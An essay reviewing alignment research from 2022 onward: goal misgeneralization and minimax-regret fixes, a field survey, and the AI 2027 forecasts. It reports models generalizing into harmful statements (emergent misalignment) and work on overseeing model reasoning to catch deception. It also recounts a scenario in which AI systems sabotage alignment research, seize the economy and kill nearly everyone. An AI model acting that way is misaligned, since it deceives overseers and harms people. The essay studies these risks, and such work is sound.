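Lanham told Wasil in their December 2022 interview that she was very excited about demonstrations of this kind. But she pointed out that they depend on people noticing and reacting well, whereas developers can simply adopt a working solution. "It tells them to be worried," she said of goal misgeneralization research. Wasil wrote in the post that concrete examples would help other machine learning researchers find problems to work on, which in effect answers her concern.

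Researchers did use the examples. Langosco's team had released its code, the maze study used the team's networks, and *CoinRun* addressed the team's best-known example of failure. But it is less clear that the paper drew in many outsiders. Two of the maze researchers had support from SERI MATS, and David Krueger co-authored both Langosco's paper and the main attempt at prevention discussed below.

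Wasil had already tried to attract newcomers by helping to launch two essay contests in November 2022, one based on Langosco's paper and one on designing AI systems that accept being shut down. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* offered up to $100,000 for an exceptional entry, with no experience necessary. Open Philanthropy gave the organisers $75,000. Langosco was an adviser and one of four announced judges, so Wasil was already working with him too when he compiled his list.

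One commenter criticised the panel after a quick look at the four judges' publications turned up only one first-author paper at a top machine learning conference, which was Langosco's. The commenter feared that established researchers would conclude that people worried about alignment had plenty of money but no senior machine learning expert willing to take them seriously. The organisers replied that they had picked judges who had thought hard about these two problems and that the contest was not mainly for established researchers. That defence is reasonable, but it also means the contest did not really test Wasil's hope that Langosco's paper would bring such researchers in.

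The organisers received 118 entries across both contests and announced the results in July 2023. According to *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*, three entries on goal misgeneralization won final prizes:

- **Thane Ruthenis ($11,000)** argued that systems latch on to things that lie upstream of the intended goal, as human love for children lies upstream of genetic success. What a system comes to value next also depends on what it already values.
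- **Pedro Afonso Oitavén de Sousa ($6,000)** proposed simplifying a network's computation in stages until it was small enough to check exhaustively.
- **Paul de Font-Reaulx ($5,000)** argued that people can predict each other's preferences because most things we value serve something else we value, and that an AI system could learn to use this structure.

The judges liked the ideas more than the solutions. John Wentworth thought Ruthenis understood one part of the problem unusually well but did not find the proposal particularly promising, and noted that Ruthenis agreed. Wentworth called de Font-Reaulx's idea novel but technically undeveloped. The contest seems to have done more to find people who could think about the problem than to make progress on it.

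### Training against the worst case

Prevention can be harder than the 2% result suggests, because it relies on the designer knowing what to vary. The CoinRun researchers knew to vary the coin's position because they had created the problem themselves.

*CoinRun* tested an approach that uses less information. Its agent trained on the usual levels, then continued to learn in levels with the coin elsewhere, without feedback on whether it was earning any reward. The paper reports that this agent generalized to the correct goal, although it had already seen the new situations before it had to handle them.

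*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) took a more general approach. It first explains why ordinary training is vulnerable. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in one maze out of 1,000, and a perfect run scores 1. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.001 points on average. Real training never finds the exact optimum, so it may well produce this mouse. The paper proves that whenever the levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one are no more common than the margin of error in training, a policy that pursues the wrong goal can score well enough to be accepted.

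Their alternative uses regret, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the score that the agent gets. An adversary looks for the levels with the most regret, and the agent trains on those:

$$\min_{\text{agent}}\;\max_{\text{levels}}\;\left(\text{best possible score}-\text{agent's score}\right)$$

If the mouse always runs to the corner, the adversary will choose mazes with the cheese somewhere else, so the shortcut stops working. The team proves that an agent that comes close enough to solving this problem will do nearly as well as possible on any mixture of the available levels.

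In practice, the improvement was substantial but incomplete. The researchers built three simple games modelled on Langosco's. To avoid going wrong, ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to be revealing in two of the games and about 1% in the third. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, all the regret-based methods worked at 1%. The strongest of these methods worked in every game with as few as one revealing level in 100,000.

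But in this version, a separate program calculated the best possible score for each level, an advantage that real training would not have. When the method had to estimate that score from the agent's own past results, it did worse than ordinary training in the game of keys and chests. The agent rarely did well on levels with few chests, so the method underestimated how much better the agent could have done on them.

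The proof also assumes that training can include the situations that reveal which goal the system has learned, and that the reward is correct in those situations. Both assumptions hold in a maze, but meeting them is a large part of the problem for a system that will work in the outside world.

### Unintended generalization in language models

More recent experiments have found language models generalizing in ways nobody intended. The best known is *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from a group around Owain Evans. The researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then sometimes gave harmful advice, or said that AI should enslave humans, in conversations unrelated to code.

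This resembles goal misgeneralization in that the model stays competent and its behaviour changes in situations far from the training examples. It differs from CoinRun, where training rewarded the right thing, because here the training itself taught the model to do something harmful. The surprise was how far the harm spread.

The two do share an underlying problem. The training examples fit "write insecure code" and "be harmful in general" about equally well, just as Langosco's training levels fit both "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand wall". One could stretch DeepMind's definition to cover this by saying the intended goal was to write bad code and otherwise behave normally. Even then, the model misbehaves only some of the time, whereas DeepMind required its own examples to show a system pursuing a goal almost optimally.

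| Work | Langosco's definition | DeepMind's definition |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, the cheese mazes, and keys and chests | Meets it | Meets it |
| The agent that follows the wrong bot (Shah and colleagues) | Meets it | Meets it |
| Gopher asking "What's 6?" | No, because it involved no reinforcement learning | Meets it |
| InstructGPT's advice on theft | Unclear, because raters may have rewarded it | Unclear, for the same reason |
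| Emergent misalignment | Related only | Related, unless one stretches the definition |

Evans's group has also found that language models can pass on behavioural traits through hidden signals in training data, an effect it calls subliminal learning. This is less closely related to Langosco's work, since the model need not confuse one goal with another.

Jan Betley, first author on *Emergent Misalignment*, had earlier received an honourable mention in the shutdown contest that Wasil helped to run. The contest was meant to find people like him, though nobody can say whether it affected his later work.

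### Langosco after the paper

Langosco stayed involved with the problem. He helped judge the first round of the contest, alongside Thomas Larsen, another of Wasil's picks, and the minimax-regret paper thanks him for helpful discussions. With Krueger and twenty others, he co-wrote a paper led by Alan Chan on the harms of increasingly agentic systems. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) cites that paper.

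Langosco also helped decide which work received money from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports AI safety research. He answered applicants' questions as someone at the fund in *All of Lauro Langosco's Comments + Replies*, his comment page on the EA Forum. He thought AI was more likely than other risks to cause an existential catastrophe. He said he would be excited to fund promising research on AI governance, but didn't see many easy opportunities there.

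## The field survey, the naive hypotheses and the brief mentions

Larsen and Lifland had discussed Langosco's paper in their survey months before Wasil praised it, and they were less enthusiastic than he was. Larsen called it "incredibly good" to be able to observe this sort of failure at all. But he felt he hadn't learned much from the experiment, because a reward can vary in many ways outside training and whatever the agent had learned was bound to be wrong for most of them. He thought the paper was quite useful for getting academics interested in safety. Wasil admired the survey partly for this kind of frankness.

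### Twenty-four approaches in 75 hours

The survey took about 75 hours. Larsen wrote about 85% of it, mostly while he was a SERI MATS scholar mentored by John Wentworth. Lifland wrote the rest and helped edit and structure it. A table at the top lists 24 organisations, university labs and individual projects, with the problem each was working on, its approach and its size. The body summarises each one and gives a verdict from Larsen, Lifland or both. They spent an average of about three hours on each entry and warned that further evidence could easily change many of their opinions.

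Their entry on Lanham's proposal is typical:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Problem | Deception |
| Approach | Have the AI reason in natural language and oversee the reasoning |
| Size | About one person's summer project, though others were working on the approach |
| Larsen's verdict | Worth exploring and clear progress, but catching deception is only a small part of the battle |
| Lifland's verdict | Promising, and much more so if something like current language models leads to AGI soon |

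Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. Like some of Lanham's readers, Larsen worried that reinforcement learning would make the reasoning less readable. He thought that how to resist that pressure was a key question for the whole approach.

Other verdicts were harsher. Larsen thought OpenAI's work mainly advanced AI capabilities, "which seems really bad". He wished the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups in the field, would communicate more and use fewer metaphors.

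Lifland was just as direct about Ought, his former employer. Ought built a research assistant, and it hoped to make AI safer by supervising how a system reasons instead of only rewarding good results. For this second plan to work, Lifland argued, three things had to happen:

1. Systems supervised in this way would have to compete with ordinary ones (10%).
2. They would have to be substantially better aligned (3%, if the first condition held).
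3. Ought would have to build AGI itself or strongly influence whoever did (1%, if the first two held).

Multiplied together, these probabilities give 0.003%. Lifland added that even such a small chance might be worth pursuing, given the stakes. A commenter objected that the last condition applies to all alignment research, since even researchers inside a leading laboratory have to persuade their colleagues. This is a good objection, because most of the other projects in the survey would also fail the same test.

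Beth Barnes was developing tests of how close language models were to being able to seek power successfully. Lifland was very excited about this work, but Larsen thought it would help only if AI progressed slowly enough for people to keep measuring it. He put the chance that progress would be too fast at about 70%. Even if progress was slow, he expected it to be hard to get companies to slow down in response to the results. Barnes went on to found METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and Lifland now bases much of his own forecasting on its findings.

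### What the comments fixed

Larsen and Lifland expected to get things wrong and cited Cunningham's Law, the internet adage that the best way to get the right answer is to post the wrong one. Researchers did correct them.

The survey's biggest gap was DeepMind, which had more than 20 people working on alignment. The survey acknowledged limited knowledge of the team's work. Rohin Shah, who worked there, replied with a long list, and a colleague added research on how AI might come to cause a catastrophe. The revised entry includes debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides for a human judge, and a method for detecting which parts of a system act as agents. It also includes externalized reasoning oversight, so DeepMind was already working on Lanham's idea.

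David Krueger called the absence of academic groups from the survey "a pretty glaring oversight", though he wasn't surprised to find it on LessWrong. Lifland offered to add any group that sent in a short write-up. Another commenter pointed out that these professors had already published their work and might be annoyed to be asked to explain it again. One of the survey's authors had spent about two hours on academic papers and found the research easy to summarise but the motives hard to work out. Someone replied that motives mattered less than technical content. Krueger and three other professors he had named eventually got entries.

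Readers also improved the format. One noticed that DeepMind's entry was, if anything, less detailed than the one on a handful of people who had been developing shard theory for a few months, and suggested listing each group's headcount and age. The finished table has a column with this information.

Other corrections were incomplete. A researcher connected with the Center on Long-Term Risk, which tries to prevent futures with extreme suffering, said that "foundational game theory research" did not accurately describe the center's scope. Larsen added a broader description to the text but left the old phrase in the table, which hurried readers are most likely to check.

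Inviting corrections made the survey better, but mainly for groups that had someone reading LessWrong. Someone also had to keep making the changes. Nearly two years later, one reader asked for an update, and another worried that a page they had saved might no longer be accurate.

### The annual reviews that replaced it

By November 2023, other people were surveying the field again. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023) said that existing maps were "mostly too old to guide you" and that researchers had no common knowledge of who was doing what, or why. Larsen and Lifland had made almost the same complaint 15 months earlier.

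This review became a series. The third edition, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), organises about 800 links. Its compilers went through every alignment paper on the main preprint server, every Alignment Forum post and a year of Twitter. They spent only about two hours on each entry and said they were specialists in almost none of it. Larsen and Lifland had spent a similar time per entry, but the Arb team was funded, covered far more work, and published its data and methods. The funding came from Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving.

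The field was too large for two people to cover in 75 hours. In 2022 the survey counted about 30 alignment researchers at OpenAI and 20 to 25 at DeepMind. Arb Research estimated that more than 500 people were "in some sense" working on just one approach, adjusting models by training on their outputs.

The reviewers were less inclined to give their own verdicts. They can be blunt, for instance about Chinese companies that often don't attempt to make their models safe. But a typical entry explains how the work is supposed to help and links to other people's criticisms, and a longer editorial became a separate piece. This probably makes the review more reliable, but it is less useful to a newcomer who wants to know what two well-informed people think, which was a large part of what Wasil had liked about the survey.

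The reviewers also admit that they mostly cover work that is easy to describe and publish, despite trying to include early ideas. Wasil's list had the same bias.

### From the survey to *AI 2027*

Larsen and Lifland moved from describing alignment research to forecasting AI. On 3 April 2025 they published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025), a detailed story about the next few years, with the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and Romeo Dean. They tried to predict accurately and to be as concrete as possible, because claims about the future are so often vague.

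Lifland described the work in a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. He wrote most of the first draft in early 2024. Larsen joined around the middle of that year, and both then worked on every part of the story. Larsen did much of the late drafting while Lifland concentrated on the forecasts behind it. Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging, which Lifland thinks probably contributed a great deal to their success.

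In the story, AI systems come close to fully automating coding in early 2027, and China steals the leading American company's model. Over the rest of the year, the systems speed up their own improvement until they are far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. They also develop their own goals. The company finds signs that the systems are sabotaging alignment research, someone leaks the evidence to *The New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

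The story then splits. If the company keeps racing, its AI systems gradually take charge of the economy and the government, and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. If the company slows down, its researchers switch to a safer way of building AI and align the next systems, though they cannot be sure of this at the time.

The authors thought the race more likely. They tried for a while to write a happier ending in which people had much longer to solve alignment, but Lifland said they had trouble writing anything that seemed realistic. They kept an ending in which a few months are enough, which requires a good deal of luck.

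The story is so detailed that it is unlikely to be right on every point. For example, its AI systems come to value things like power for their own sake, much as Langosco's agent kept collecting keys it didn't need. Lifland recalled giving that outcome perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

### Later, then sooner

The title suggested a firmer prediction than the team was making. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander explained that Kokotajlo's median for the explosive phase had already slipped to 2028 and that other members' medians were later. He suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. The team later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year, though their medians were somewhat later.

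Lifland was among the more cautious. In the 2022 survey, his median estimate for AGI was some 25 to 30 years away, while Larsen's was about ten. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) gives his April 2025 median for a "superhuman coder", an AI better than a company's best programmers, as 2030, with an 80% range from 2026 to beyond 2050. A month later he revised his two models, and the forecast from each moved two years later.

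The blogger titotal then found mistakes in the forecasting model. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed to fix most of them and paid a $500 bounty. They didn't think the criticism overturned their main conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. However, Lifland later conceded that it might move their median significantly.

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the story's predictions with events. It found that quantitative progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, though most qualitative predictions were on schedule. By July, with more data, the team put the pace at about 75%.

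Their expectations then moved closer again. The milestones below differ, so the dates are not directly comparable:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | A company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Kokotajlo's median: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | The same | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | A company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 |
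| November 2026 | The same | All the forecasters: likely in 2027 |

Lifland's forecast moved about as much as Kokotajlo's in April, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Their main guide had been the length of coding task an AI can handle, but they came to prefer a measure of how much AI was speeding up software engineers at the leading companies.

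The November revision was much larger. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put events five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. They now also put the chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. All this assumes that nobody deliberately slows development.

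The estimate behind the revision is rough, since METR would not have been surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3. The forecasters published quickly, warned of possible errors and could not settle why their model had been so wrong. Of the several other methods they tried, extending a chart of how much of its research Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and extending self-reported productivity gains gives mid-2028. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, although two of the main inputs concern the same company. 2027 or 2028 seems better supported as the likely date than 2027 alone.

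Larsen and Lifland have also begun to recommend policy. Their next scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, July 2026), describes what they think governments should do. In it, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In November, Lifland and colleagues called it incredibly urgent to pause or substantially slow the development of the most advanced AI. Larsen had already argued in the 2022 survey that technical research would not be enough without cooperation to buy time.

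### Thinking before reading

Shoshannah Tekofsky instead wrote down her own guesses about how to solve the alignment problem before reading what researchers thought. If she later noticed herself becoming less creative, she could go back to the list and see how the problem had looked to her before she learned the usual terms.

Wasil, who expected none of the guesses to work, worried that people who learn a field begin to think like everyone else in it. He said phrases such as "inner/outer alignment" and "latent knowledge" start to appear in a newcomer's thoughts and bring a ready-made way of dividing up the problem.

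The exercise was reasonable in 2022, because nobody had a solution that newcomers could learn instead. Larsen and Lifland were enthusiastic about Refine, a programme for developing unusual research ideas. Larsen reasoned that no existing approach looked very promising, so a new way of seeing the problem was more likely to succeed. The exercise also takes little effort, and a newcomer can do it properly only once.

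However, most of a beginner's ideas will be old or will fail for reasons that experienced researchers already know. If the beginner publishes them, somebody else has to spend time explaining this. Writing a guess down can also make the beginner want to defend it. The method therefore depends on the beginner later reading enough to see where each guess fails and whether any part of it is right.

Other newcomers heard similar advice. *Miscellaneous First-Pass Alignment Thoughts* begins by explaining that "many people" had recommended writing down naive hypotheses as a way to develop ideas and get feedback. But its author had already been studying alignment for a couple of months, and the first hypothesis concerns "inner misalignment" and cites Evan Hubinger's comparison of existing proposals. Writing the hypotheses down may well have been useful, but it came too late to keep the field's vocabulary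 from influencing the author, which was the benefit Wasil had stressed. It is unclear whether the advice came from Tekofsky's example.

Tekofsky later worked with AI Digest, which explains AI developments to the public. She wrote about its AI Village, where AI agents pursue open-ended goals together while anyone can watch. This work has little to do with her early hypotheses, but it still involves observing before interpreting.

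### Shard theory, brain-like AI and Vivek Hebbar

Shard theory holds that reward strengthens whatever tendencies led to it, so a learning system does not come to want reward itself. The system ends up with several values that different situations bring out, so developers should use reward to teach the values they want. Lifland doubted the core claims but liked the research people were proposing, while a commenter on the survey complained that well-informed people had understood the point about reward for years. The clearest experimental result came from the study of Langosco's maze network. Quintin Pope went on to argue against some of the most pessimistic views of AI. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), he rejected comparisons between AI training and evolution, because evolution shaped human learning only indirectly through genes, whereas developers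 train the whole AI system directly. By 2025, Alex Turner had joined Google DeepMind, where he worked on steering its Gemini models. Arb Research also lists him among the people working on inoculation prompting, in which developers ask a model to misbehave mildly during training so that it doesn't learn to misbehave in general. This technique fits shard theory's concern with what training reinforces, but it doesn't depend on the theory being right.

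Steven Byrnes asks how people could align an AI that learned and thought roughly as a human brain does. Humans seem to care robustly about some things, so understanding how the brain achieves this might help engineers build an AI that does too. About four people were doing this work, according to the 2022 survey. Larsen, who had not read the whole series, expected useful ideas from it but put the chance that AGI would be brain-like at only about 30%. Byrnes has since concentrated on how the brain produces social instincts such as compassion. The strongest systems are still language models, so the programme's value still depends mainly on a different kind of AI being built.

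Wasil was looking forward to Vivek Hebbar's future work. Hebbar later joined Redwood Research, where he has written about when training changes a model's goals rather than only its behaviour. Langosco had studied a similar question in video games.
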